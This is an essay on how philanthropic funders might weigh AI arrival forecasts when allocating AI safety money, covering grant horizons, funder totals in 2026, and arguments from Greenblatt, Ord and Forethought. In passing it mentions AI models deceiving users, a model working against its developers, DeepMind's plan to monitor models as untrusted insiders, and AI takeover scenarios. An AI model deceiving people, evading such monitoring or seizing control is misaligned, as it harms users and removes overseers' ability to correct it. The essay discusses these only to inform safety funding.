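# How funders should weight long-horizon forecasts when allocating AI safety money

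## What funders must decide, and with how much money

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent catastrophes caused by people misusing advanced AI systems or by developers losing control of them. AI companies pay for some of this work, but researchers outside the companies depend heavily on philanthropists, who expect to give between one and two billion dollars in 2026. These donors do not know when the systems they worry about most will arrive or which research will matter.

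Suppose a funder has $2 million. One group of researchers offers to spend it over the next year testing whether current AI models deceive their users. A university offers to spend it on a five-year doctoral programme whose first students would finish in 2032. The funder could also leave the money invested and reconsider in 2030. If very powerful AI arrives in 2029, the doctoral students will be halfway through their theses. If it arrives in 2047, the students will be senior researchers, but the tests will have covered models that nobody has used for two decades. Waiting keeps both options open, but very powerful AI may arrive before the money is spent.

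### Three decisions

A forecast of AI's arrival can affect how fast a funder spends, which kinds of work it pays for, and how much money it keeps in reserve. People often treat these as one decision, but a forecast can justify changing one without justifying a change to another.

A funder sets its pace with a spending schedule, the share of its capital it plans to spend each year. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, is now spending faster. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, gives two reasons for doing so in global health. More donors are coming, so a dollar saves more lives now than it will once they have paid for the cheapest programmes. Charities also need time to hire and plan before they can use much larger sums. Both reasons apply fairly well to AI safety, and neither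 depends on when advanced AI will arrive.

Choosing between kinds of work, here the test and the doctorates, depends on a forecast more than funders' other choices do.

Holding back is different from spending slowly. A funder can plan to spend nearly everything within ten years and still keep a tenth of it free for something nobody foresaw, such as a promising new line of research or a collapse in other donors' wealth. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies lose something like 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that several of the main safety donors hold much of their wealth in AI. One commenter passed on a chatbot's estimate of 10% and would have guessed higher. A crash of that kind would probably go with slower AI progress, so a reserve held in AI shares would shrink just as the number of years it had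 to cover grew. (Another commenter thought this might not matter much, because safety money would be worth far less in such a world.)

### How long grants take to pay off

Some grants produce results within months. These include grants for testing current models and small awards for a single experiment. For example, *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), from the AI company Thinking Machines, offers credits of up to $50,000 for work on open models. Building a good test takes longer than running one, but the test can be used on several generations of models. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) cites Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks from Stanford that testers now routinely run on new models before release. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder in the field and helped pay for Cybench.

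New organisations usually need two to five years. In August 2023 four donors gave $143,000 to start a research group called Timaeus. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, the group grew, merged with another called Resolution, and came to share in a $160 million grant that Coefficient Giving announced in July 2026. That grant, Coefficient's largest for AI safety, came about three years after the seed money. Manifund, a platform for small grants, chose the case to advertise its own programme, and the larger grant is better evidence of another funder's confidence than of reduced risk. Still, the case gives a fair idea of the time involved. Coefficient's *Project Tailwind*, a 2026 call for people to found new AI safety organisations, relies on a similar schedule.

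Doctoral scholarships, basic theory and new academic institutes tend to take five years or more to produce useful results. Coefficient has supported all three. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of who funds what, lists $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. The boundaries between time horizons are loose, since a good doctoral student may publish something useful in the second year.

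### A timeline is a spread of dates

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level. One common level is transformative AI, meaning AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, though forecasters differ on the exact threshold. Coefficient writes that many experts expect smarter-than-human systems within the next decade. This gives a funder some information, but the funder needs a probability for each year to use the forecast in a calculation.

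Here is an invented forecast, made as of the end of 2026. (It is a lognormal curve with a median of ten years and a spread of 1 on the log scale, for anyone who wants to check the arithmetic.)

- The most likely single year is 2030.
- The median, the date by which arrival is as likely as not, is the end of 2036.
- The 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest 10% and the latest 10% of the probability, runs from 2029 to about 2063.

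These years lie so far apart because AI cannot arrive earlier than today but could arrive very late, which gives the forecast a long tail of late dates. Two people could quote 2030 and 2036 from this same forecast and think they disagree. A funder who plans only for 2030, the most likely year, is planning for less than 7% of the probability. The chance that AI has arrived by the end of that year is only 18%.

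### The basic rule

The value of a grant is the sum, over all possible dates, of the probability of each date times the good that the grant does if AI arrives then:

$$V(g)=\sum_t p(t)\,v(g,t)$$

Here *p(t)* is the probability that AI arrives at date *t*, and *v(g,t)* is the good that grant *g* does if AI arrives then. For a fixed amount of money or work, *v(g,t)* is the grant's leverage at date *t*.

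The $2 million choice can serve as an example. The table groups the dates into short timelines (arrival around 2029), medium (around 2036) and long (2047 or later). Forecast A assigns probabilities of 25% to short, 40% to medium and 35% to long timelines, while forecast B assigns 60%, 30% and 10%. All the numbers are invented, and the units of good are arbitrary.

| Use of the money | Good if short | Good if medium | Good if long | Value under A | Value under B |
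|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-year test | 10 | 4 | 2 | 4.8 | 7.4 |
| Doctoral programme | 0 | 8 | 10 | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| Nothing yet | 1 | 6 | 9 | 5.8 | 3.3 |

The doctoral programme comes out ahead under forecast A, and the test comes out well ahead under forecast B, so the choice depends on the forecast. It also depends on how much good each project would do. If the test would do 20 units of good in the short case instead of 10, its value under A would rise to 7.3 and it would beat the doctoral programme with the same forecast. Funders argue a great deal about the probabilities and much less about the estimates of good, which are at least as uncertain and affect the result just as much.

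Diminishing returns complicate the rule, because each extra dollar spent on the same thing achieves less than the one before. The first $2 million of model testing may be worth 10 units in the short case, but the twentieth $2 million will be worth less, because the best teams and the most useful tests already have money. A funder should therefore apply the rule to the next dollar, and a large funder will usually end up with several kinds of grant even if it is sure of its forecast. It should compare whole portfolios, meaning sets of grants chosen for their combined effect.

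The other complication is that the rule needs a *p(t)*, and there may be no agreed one. Under deep uncertainty, informed people cannot agree on the probabilities or on the right model. One careful forecaster might hold A and another B after reading the same evidence. A funder can average the two forecasts, pick one, or look for grants that do tolerably under both. Funders can also disagree about what counts as good, and some respond by dividing their money between worldviews, which are sets of debatable values and beliefs that each favour one kind of giving.

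### Who pays for AI safety in late 2026

AI safety funding was tiny until recently. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* collects earlier estimates of about $9 million for 2017 and about $40 million for 2019. The 2019 estimate covers only donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money to wherever it does the most good. The table gives Manifund's figures for the larger funders as of 1 November 2026, in millions of dollars. Many of these figures are best guesses from public information.

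| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |

With a few smaller funds added, the totals are roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. The 2026 total overstates AI safety funding because it includes Coefficient's $1 billion budget for all catastrophic risks and counts some money twice where one fund gives through another. Even so, funding is growing fast. *Announcing Trace*, which introduces Manifund's database of past grants, puts the database's total for AI safety funding since 2003 at $2.8 billion, including rough estimates.

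Coefficient finds and recommends grants, and most of the money comes from Good Ventures. The field depends on the couple behind Good Ventures even more than Coefficient's row suggests. Moskovitz also provided about $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and he is among the first backers of Lightcone Commons. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provided the rest of the money for that round. If Good Ventures changed its view of timelines, much of the field's money would therefore move. A donor with $2 million can instead take the field's overall mix as given and look for what it lacks.

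Government grants are small by comparison. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of just over £27 million, some of it from private backers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences.

### What an outside donor can add

Coefficient Giving said in its October 2025 essay that it can typically offer outside donors opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants, the ones Good Ventures would drop first if it had less to give.

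Coefficient gives four reasons for the claim. First, Good Ventures turns down some strong opportunities, which Coefficient says may include conservative policy groups. Second, many grantees, especially in policy, need several funders to be credible, and some cap the share they will take from any one funder, so an outside dollar can let Good Ventures give about one more. Third, independent donors catch mistakes. Coefficient admits it was slow to expand technical safety grants and is glad the Tactical Opportunities Fund was already making some. Fourth, the field is short of money. Coefficient estimated that climate philanthropy, at $9 to $15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times the size of AI safety philanthropy in 2024.

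The essay is an appeal for donors and gives no calculation for its range, so the multiple deserves some caution. The last reason does little to support it, because a shortage across the field makes Good Ventures' own marginal grants valuable too. That reason has also weakened since, as climate giving at its 2023 level would be only five to eight times as large as AI safety funding on Manifund's 2026 total. The matching argument counts in full only if the dollar from Good Ventures would otherwise have done nothing, and Good Ventures would presumably have spent it on something else. The arguments from scope and independence are better and don't depend on AI timelines. A right-of-centre donor who can fund a group that Good Ventures will not fund has an advantage under both forecasts A and B, but only while such donors are rare.

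### The money that may come next

They may not be rare for long. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, which *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) values at $112 billion at the offer price. That is about sixty times Manifund's total for AI safety in 2026. The company has also committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, and its board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline (Anthropic, *Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) put the 5% stake at about $74 billion at the market close on 23 November. Employees' own pledges add perhaps $23 billion, and matching shares from the company add more than twice that.

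Almost none of this money is available yet. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders' restrictions can last up to a year from the sale, with some shares free after about six months. Shares that employees put into donor-advised funds (charitable accounts with no yearly payout requirement) may stay there even longer. The Public Benefit Fund has no timetable for paying out. Anthropic's share filing describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not yet settled amounts, dates or recipients. All of these sums also rise and fall with the share price.

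Very little of this wealth is committed to AI safety. Canelakes lists Anthropic's promises so far as $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places people at nonprofits to help them use AI, $50 million for charities in the San Francisco area, and $40 million for Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Only the last is close to AI safety, and it counts as political spending, which Anthropic has ruled out for the shares in the new fund. The company also says that its safety research will stay in-house, and it gives help for workers unsettled by AI as an example of what the fund might support. The founders and staff may well give generously to outside safety groups, but a funder drawing up a 2027 budget has no figure for those donations.

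Funders also need people who can spend the money well. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports a projection by Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, the announcement of a public database of funding opportunities, argues that AI safety has too few people who can choose grants. The OpenAI Foundation is an extreme case. It holds 26% of OpenAI, a stake that Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, puts at about $130 billion. Manifund expects the foundation to give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, about 0.2% of that stake, and could find the names of only three people working on those grants.

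## The case for funding as if advanced AI will come soon

One response to uncertainty about when advanced AI will arrive is to aim most of the effort at early arrival, even though it may well take longer. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argued for this in early 2026 in a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, who recommends planning for a wide spread of dates. Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development within two and a half years (around September 2028), and a 50% chance within five (around March 2031). Full automation would mean that AI systems could build their successors without human researchers.

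On these numbers, advanced AI is as likely as not to take more than five years, so the case for funding as if it will come soon also depends on whether work does more good if AI comes early. Greenblatt thinks it does, and concludes that most people in the field, or at least most of its talent, should focus on short timelines. Greenblatt's argument is about researchers' time, and some of the reasons for it are weaker when applied to money.

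### Four reasons for higher leverage

Safety work is more neglected if AI comes early. If AI automates its own research in 2028, only safety work finished by then can help. If it does so in 2040, governments and many new researchers will have had another twelve years, and one more project matters less. This argument is strong for researchers, who can't save a year of work in 2027 for use in 2035, but weaker for donors, who can save their money. On short timelines, skilled people may also be scarcer than dollars, which is why Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) concludes that the arrival dates at which funding helps most are later than those at which direct work helps most. That shortage matters most to a donor with hundreds of millions to give. A donor with $2 million who knows a good team that could start next month still gets most of the added impact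 of funding neglected work.

Plans for early arrival can also be more specific. Someone planning for 2028 can name the likely companies, the kind of model and the American president, but for 2045 they would have to guess at all three. This helps funders because a grant pays for a particular piece of work. But a funder who can name the likely companies still doesn't know whether any of them will build the AI by then. At the start of 2025 Greenblatt put 25% on full automation by the start of 2029. He cut this to about 15% later that year, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). By April 2026 he was a little below 30% for the end of 2028. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* he credits the rise largely to unexpectedly good results on big software projects, and calls his guesses "pretty reflectively unstable".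 A funder who rebuilt its portfolio at each revision would have changed course twice in about sixteen months.

The third reason is that early arrival is more dangerous, which leaves more risk to remove. Greenblatt says this step depends on his views about the size of the risk and the best ways to reduce it. A simple model shows how. Suppose a grant shifts the log-odds of catastrophe by a small fixed amount δ. It then lowers a risk *p* by about

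$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\delta$$

which is largest when *p* is 50%. If the risk is 40% with early arrival and 15% with late arrival, the grant removes almost twice as much risk in the early case. If the risks are 95% and 60%, it removes only a fifth as much. So this reason should persuade people who think a short schedule is dangerous but survivable. Someone close to despair about early arrival should draw the opposite conclusion. It makes no difference here whether the resource is money or time.

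The last reason is that people think more concretely about near events, which Greenblatt expects to protect them from some biases. This mainly benefits researchers. Grantmakers benefit somewhat too, because they soon learn whether a one-year project worked, but that is true of any one-year project, even one meant to prepare for advanced AI arriving later.

### What the work is worth if AI is late

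Greenblatt also expects work aimed at early arrival to stay fairly useful and do little harm if AI arrives late, while work aimed at late arrival tends to be less useful if AI arrives early. This claim has some merit. A team that spends 2027 testing models will be better at testing different models in 2032, but a half-finished doctorate may be useless if AI arrives early.

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* disputes the second half of the claim. AI systems could continue a half-developed line of research much faster, so starting one may be worthwhile even with few years left. One reply is that AI companies would keep most of their computing power for their own research, so safety researchers would have to persuade the companies' leaders to share it. The same speed-up would also apply to dangerous capabilities.

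How much the asymmetry matters is easy to calculate. Compare a grant aimed at early arrival with another that does no good unless AI is late. Let *p* be the chance of early arrival, and *r* the share of its value that the first grant keeps if AI is late. The first grant is the better choice if the good it does in the early case is more than *L* times the good the other does in the late case, where

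$$L=\frac{1-p}{p+(1-p)\,r}$$

| Chance of early arrival | *L* if the grant keeps no value when AI is late | *L* if it keeps 20% | *L* if it keeps half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5.7 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 25% | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

If there is a 25% chance that advanced AI comes soon, a grant that becomes worthless when AI is late has to be three times as good in its best case as its rival is in its own. If the grant keeps a fifth of its value when AI is late, it has to be about twice as good. This is roughly why, under forecast A in the $2 million example, the one-year test was a worse choice than the doctorates until its early value was doubled.

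It is hard to say whether real grants reach a ratio of two or three. In *Timelines to what?*, tlevin (2026) starts from Greenblatt's view of when the most important decisions about AI will fall, which puts 15% of their importance before 2029, 45% from 2029 to 2036 and 40% later. To reflect leverage, tlevin then tries multiplying the first share by three and dividing the last by three. After rescaling, the years before 2029 account for 44% of the total and those after 2036 for 13%.

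Applying the multipliers can reverse a decision. tlevin considers a two-year master's degree, taken in 2027 and 2028, that makes its holder 40% more effective until 2036. Without the multipliers, the student gives up 15 points of importance and gains 18 (40% of the next 45), so the degree is worth taking. With them, the student gives up 44 points and gains 17. A scholarship funder faces the same calculation.

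The multipliers are very rough, though. They come from median answers to a slightly different question in an internal Coefficient Giving survey from 2024, and tlevin, who works there but posts in a personal capacity, says they may be "totally wrong". If the advantage before 2029 were 1.5 instead of three, and the discount after 2036 were only a third, the early years would account for 24% and the late years 28%. tlevin also doubts that the field's current mix is far from the original result, so even a funder who accepts the multipliers may find little to change.

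### Grants for the next two years

A funder who accepts the case should look for methods that developers can apply to the models they already train, and for tests of what those models can do. It should also pay for detailed plans, such as one for what a government would do in the first month after learning that a company had automated its research. Speed matters more than usual, because a six-month grant review would use up more than a quarter of the 21 months left before September 2028.

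Google DeepMind has planned its own safety work in much this way. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) say they are highly uncertain about timelines but find it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030. They therefore want an "anytime" approach, with measures the company could put in place quickly if necessary. Some other research might give stronger theoretical guarantees but may not be ready in time, so they concentrate on measures that fit how developers train models now, and accept some imperfections.

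Shah and colleagues propose two layers of defense in case a model works against its developers. In training, AI systems help people judge answers that people could not easily check alone, and the developer uses those judgments to shape the model. In use, the developer treats the model as an untrusted insider, limiting what it can reach and monitoring what it does. They leave some of the new risks from superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, for later work.

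A developer can justify all of this without thinking that 2030 is likely. For an outside funder, though, the example weakens the argument that this work is neglected, because the companies already pay for many of the methods that are nearly ready. Outside money probably adds more where company staff are badly placed to do the work. For instance, a company can't independently check its own safety claims.

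### Paying for more time

If AI comes early, even a well-funded research programme may not finish in time. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (Dickens, 2025) makes this point about the problems that would remain after researchers learned to make AI do what people intend, such as mass unemployment or the treatment of AI systems that might have feelings. People write research agendas on these problems as though there will be time to complete them. Dickens thinks pausing AI is the best response if timelines are short, but is less sure that it is best across all timelines. On this view, a funder who wants to hedge against AI arriving early would pay for efforts to delay it.

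Dickens applies the same view to his own donations. *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024) favours advocacy for rules to pause or slow AI because alignment research may well not succeed in time. *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025) adds that policy and advocacy are much more neglected than technical research. *Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness* is slightly softer, arguing that some people should keep doing alignment research but nobody should base a strategy on it succeeding soon.

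There is work in this area for funders to support. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, drafts a treaty that would halt dangerous advances and keep today's safe uses. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its plan would slow research, force companies to be more open and spread power across more companies and countries.

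Measures to slow AI can produce only a short delay. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new frontier model for their own AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this proposal using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted delayed it by 37 days. The delays were short because researchers would keep using the previous frontier model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He expects this to need an international deal, because America's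 lead over China is much shorter than that.

Four months could still be worth a lot to a funder. At Manifund's somewhat high estimate of $1.85 billion a year, donors would fund about $640 million of extra work in 126 days. By that crude measure, a campaign with a one in twenty chance of winning the 60-day rule would be worth about $32 million. This calculation assumes the extra work would be as good as the work an average grant funds, and it ignores everything else society might do with the time.

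When campaigners try to slow work on making AI more capable, their chance of getting a law or treaty matters much more than the number of people it would cover, because it would bind them all at once. Some may object that if 300 people work on alignment and 30,000 on making AI more capable, slowing the larger group seems a hundred times harder than adding to the smaller one. That would be right if campaigners had to persuade the 30,000 one at a time.

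As tlevin points out, American donor-advised funds cannot pay for political campaigns or 501(c)(4) advocacy groups. If Anthropic's employees put much of their wealth into such funds, money for technical research could grow far faster than money for this kind of advocacy. Donors without that restriction would then have an advantage in funding work that buys time.

### Racing, and years that pass

The belief that powerful AI will arrive soon has also given companies a reason to hurry. The argument is that if it is coming soon whatever anyone does, a careful company should be at the front. Critics accuse Anthropic of reasoning this way and advancing AI capabilities as a result. Amodei, as quoted by Lifland, rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

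Anthropic put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, as *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei calls this delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that expects advanced AI soon can evidently still delay training, but competition limits how long it feels able to wait.

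The objection is weak against grants for independent tests or treaty drafting, which don't put any company ahead. It is stronger against grants that only make sense if a favoured company wins, and a funder can turn those down. Funders whose wealth is in AI shares have a particular reason to be careful, because they profit if that company does well.

Warnings that name a year are a more awkward problem. When the AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that matches top human experts at nearly all mental work was 2028, and co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. By January 2026, their medians were the end of 2030 and the start of 2035. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complains that newspapers treated 2027 as a confident prediction and exaggerated the change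 by comparing the old most likely year with a new median. Anthropic may soon have the same trouble, because it has predicted extremely powerful AI by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt expects events to have clearly falsified this prediction by the middle of that year.

The year in the title probably helped *AI 2027* find readers, including, according to Axios, Vice President JD Vance. But a forecast that names a year loses credibility if AI arrives later, which weakens the claim that work aimed at early arrival does little harm in that case. Funders can ask grantees to give a range and a probability, and to explain that they are preparing early because early arrival would be so dangerous. This will probably have a limited effect, because the AI Futures Project had stressed its uncertainty several times in the scenario itself.

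## The case for funding across the whole range of possible dates

Greenblatt was replying to Ord's essay *Broad Timelines*, from Forethought in March 2026. Ord argues that too many well-informed people disagree about when AI will arrive for anyone to be confident of a narrow range of years. Somebody who is sure that AI will arrive by 2030 has to think that the experts who expect it in the 2040s are almost certainly wrong. These experts come from several fields and rely on different evidence, and Ord thinks no single person can judge all of it. He concludes that everyone should give real weight to both early and late dates and plan for the whole range.

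Ord's own forecast is for transformative AI, which he defines as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. Wiblin (2026) interviewed him that July for *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* and got the same median.

Ord also points out that the best-known forecasters already hold broad distributions. Kokotajlo is known for short timelines, but Ord reads his forecast as giving a 28% chance that AI matches top human experts at nearly all mental work during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next term, 13% during the one after and 24% later.

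This is a good argument for a wide spread of dates, but a much weaker guide to where the middle should be. Ord gives about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years, while Greenblatt gives even odds of fully automated AI research in the same period. Some of that gap comes from the different thresholds, since AI would probably automate its own research before it transformed the world. The rest is disagreement, even though both hold broad distributions, and it matters a great deal for a grant that takes five years to produce results.

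### The cost of a slow payoff

Ord gives the example of a book, which he reckons needs about five years to have much effect, counting the time to plan it, sell it to a publisher, write it and wait for readers to act on it. If there is only a 1 in 5 chance that AI arrives first, the book keeps 80% of the value it would have had with no deadline, though Ord used to think there was no time left for another one. On Greenblatt's numbers, it would keep about half.

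The 80% is a little high because it assumes the whole benefit arrives at the five-year mark. Under the invented forecast with a median of ten years, a project that delivers its whole benefit after five years keeps 76% of its value. A doctoral programme whose graduates do useful work at a steady rate from year five to year ten keeps about 62%, because AI may arrive partway through that period. That loss is still far from a reason to reject the programme.

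Ord also discounts later work because safety is more neglected now than it will be later, and he thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. If the field doubles in five years, and an extra project then does half as much good as it would today, the book's 80% falls to 40%. A five-year project would therefore have to look two and a half times as good as one with immediate benefits, or four times as good with Greenblatt's even odds.

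Some projects may well meet that standard. Ord guesses that, even after both discounts, about half of the people whose best option takes five to ten years should stick with it, because a person's best option is often several times better than their next best. He told Wiblin that losing 20% or even 50% of a project's value is easy to accept if the project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as the alternative.

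The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends mostly on those multiples, and Ord's examples give little idea of how common they are. He cites Giving What We Can, which he co-founded to encourage people to donate part of their income and which has gained more than 10,000 members in 17 years. He also cites his book *The Precipice* and the growth of AI governance from one researcher's idea into a field of hundreds. He chose all of these examples after they had succeeded. A funder reading proposals in 2009 would presumably have seen many that sounded as good but later failed.

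### Preparing for more than one world

By 2035 a crash may have wiped out some of today's leading AI companies, and China may have caught up in making chips. Unemployment caused by AI may have made strict regulation popular. Ord concludes that planners should put less weight on methods that depend on the details of the present, and more on ideas that could not work yet. For example, a European alternative to an American national AI programme would be pointless if AI were two years away but could be very important if it were ten years away.

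He still wants to hedge against early arrival, and would give it somewhat more effort than its probability alone justifies because the world would be least prepared for it. He thinks governments do far too little of this hedging. He also thinks people who already work on AI safety may do too much, and may have moved from hedging against early arrival to betting on it. He admits he can't be sure, because it is hard to see everything the field is doing.

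Ord compares the situation to a town near a volcano. Some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more, so the town needs an evacuation plan now and should also start on earthworks that will take years to build. Different people can do the two jobs. Ord recommends that the field cover every plausible period while individuals specialise, which puts most of the responsibility for balance on the largest funders. Coefficient Giving can ask whether anyone is preparing for 2040. A donor with $2 million can spend it all on one period, as long as other donors haven't all picked the same one.

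Some of the work that would matter if AI arrives late has to start early, because its steps must happen in sequence. A doctorate that starts in 2032 ends in about 2037, however much money the funder has saved. Similarly, a candidate for state office may need a decade to reach a national one. Donors can postpone work that they can buy quickly, such as a test of a new model. They can concentrate on 2028 for now and fund that work in 2032 if AI has not come by then.

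### Forethought's three scenarios

In a January 2026 note for Forethought, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor tried to estimate how much good a given effort would do under each of three possible dates for the full automation of AI research and development. Greenblatt also uses full automation as the threshold.

- In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies gets there first, and better software then drives very fast progress. No binding international agreement exists. The AI safety community is rich from its AI shares but can't spend most of the money in time.
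- In the 2035 scenario, the United States probably still leads, but China has a substantial chance. Governments and businesses have had years to get used to AI at roughly its present level.
- In the 2045 scenario, the two countries are about equally likely to lead. Safety researchers understand the problem better and have more money, though they may have fewer good ways to spend it.

MacAskill and Taylor then separate two ways of doing good. A funder can reduce the chance of AI takeover, meaning that AI systems seize control from people. It can also improve the future that follows if people avoid a takeover, for instance by making it harder for a small group to use AI to stage a coup. If *P* is the chance of avoiding takeover and *K* is the value of the future when people do avoid it, a small change is worth roughly

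$$\Delta V \approx \Delta P \cdot K + P\cdot\Delta K$$

The first term is the value of reducing takeover risk, and the second is the value of improving the future. Preventing a takeover is worth more if the surviving world is better, but arguments about leverage usually consider only Δ*P*, the amount of risk a grant can remove. MacAskill and Taylor put the surviving world's value, *K*, 30–50% higher in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, and 55–90% higher than in the 2045 one. A grant therefore has to cut takeover risk by about 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good as a one-point cut in the 2035 scenario.

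MacAskill and Taylor think an experienced researcher or policymaker who can start today may well beat that ratio, and should concentrate on early arrival. They doubt that money can beat it, because nobody could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in a year or two. Projects need time to grow, and new staff need training. With a later date, donors can raise their spending gradually. MacAskill and Taylor also expect progress to be slower after a later arrival, so there might be a long period when AI systems can do the work of human researchers and remain under control. A funder could then hire as many of these systems as it could afford, all equally skilled, without having to find and train them. But governments and others would be spending more by then, which would leave fewer neglected opportunities.

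The point about hiring AI researchers is the most interesting one for funders. It gives them a reason to still have money in 2035, but little help in choosing between grants in 2027. The option of later spending the same money on a thousand AI researchers doesn't make a doctoral programme more valuable, and may make it less valuable.

For grants that aim to improve the future after a takeover is avoided, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively favour longer timelines, such as 2045. They expect *P* to be higher then, so an improvement is more likely to matter. They are less sure about Δ*K*, because outsiders might have little influence over an AI project run by a government, and still less over one in China. Dickens does not expect direct research on the questions involved to make meaningful progress in the next ten years, since some comparable questions in philosophy have seen very little progress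 in 300. He would rather fund efforts that make it more likely somebody eventually solves them. If he is right, direct research would achieve little in the 2035 scenario, and a few more years might not help much either.

### The guesses behind the estimate

The figures for *K* come from an appendix in which MacAskill and Taylor each estimated four probabilities for each date and multiplied them. Extreme concentration of power means fewer than 20 people control nearly all of the world's resources. "Good enough values" means enough influential people start with values that careful thought would develop in a good direction. The last row covers failures such as settling on a set of values too early or not striking bargains between people with different values. The products here are recalculated from the two authors' estimates.

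| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
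| Product | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Forethought printed 0.14 for Taylor's 2045 product, which looks like a mistake. With the corrected figure, 2035 comes out about 75% higher than 2045 on Taylor's numbers, rather than the 93% given in the appendix. On MacAskill's inputs, 2035 is about 62% higher.

All the inputs are guesses, but the row on concentration of power includes some calculation. For instance, Taylor assumes a 10%, 30% or 50% chance, depending on the date, that China gains a decisive lead over every other country, and assumes that extreme concentration of power then follows about half the time. The other rows list considerations and then give a number. Taylor calls these numbers "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is particularly unsure about the last row.

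Nearly all of 2035's advantage over 2027 comes from the last two rows. If the calculation stopped after the first two, 2035 would be only about 4% better on Taylor's numbers and 6% better on MacAskill's. MacAskill and Taylor acknowledge that making the estimates on a different day could easily have put the 2027 scenario on top, and they write that the idea of counting *K* matters more than their figures for it. A funder should probably treat the 30–50% as a reason not to assume that early arrival has the most leverage, rather than as a precise multiplier.

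### Dividing a budget between dates

To turn probabilities and leverage into a budget, a funder also needs to know how quickly returns diminish. Cotton-Barratt (2015) suggests in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that if nobody knows how hard a problem is, even to within a factor of ten, the chance of solving it should rise roughly with the logarithm of the effort. Going from $10 million to $20 million then helps about as much as going from $100 million to $200 million.

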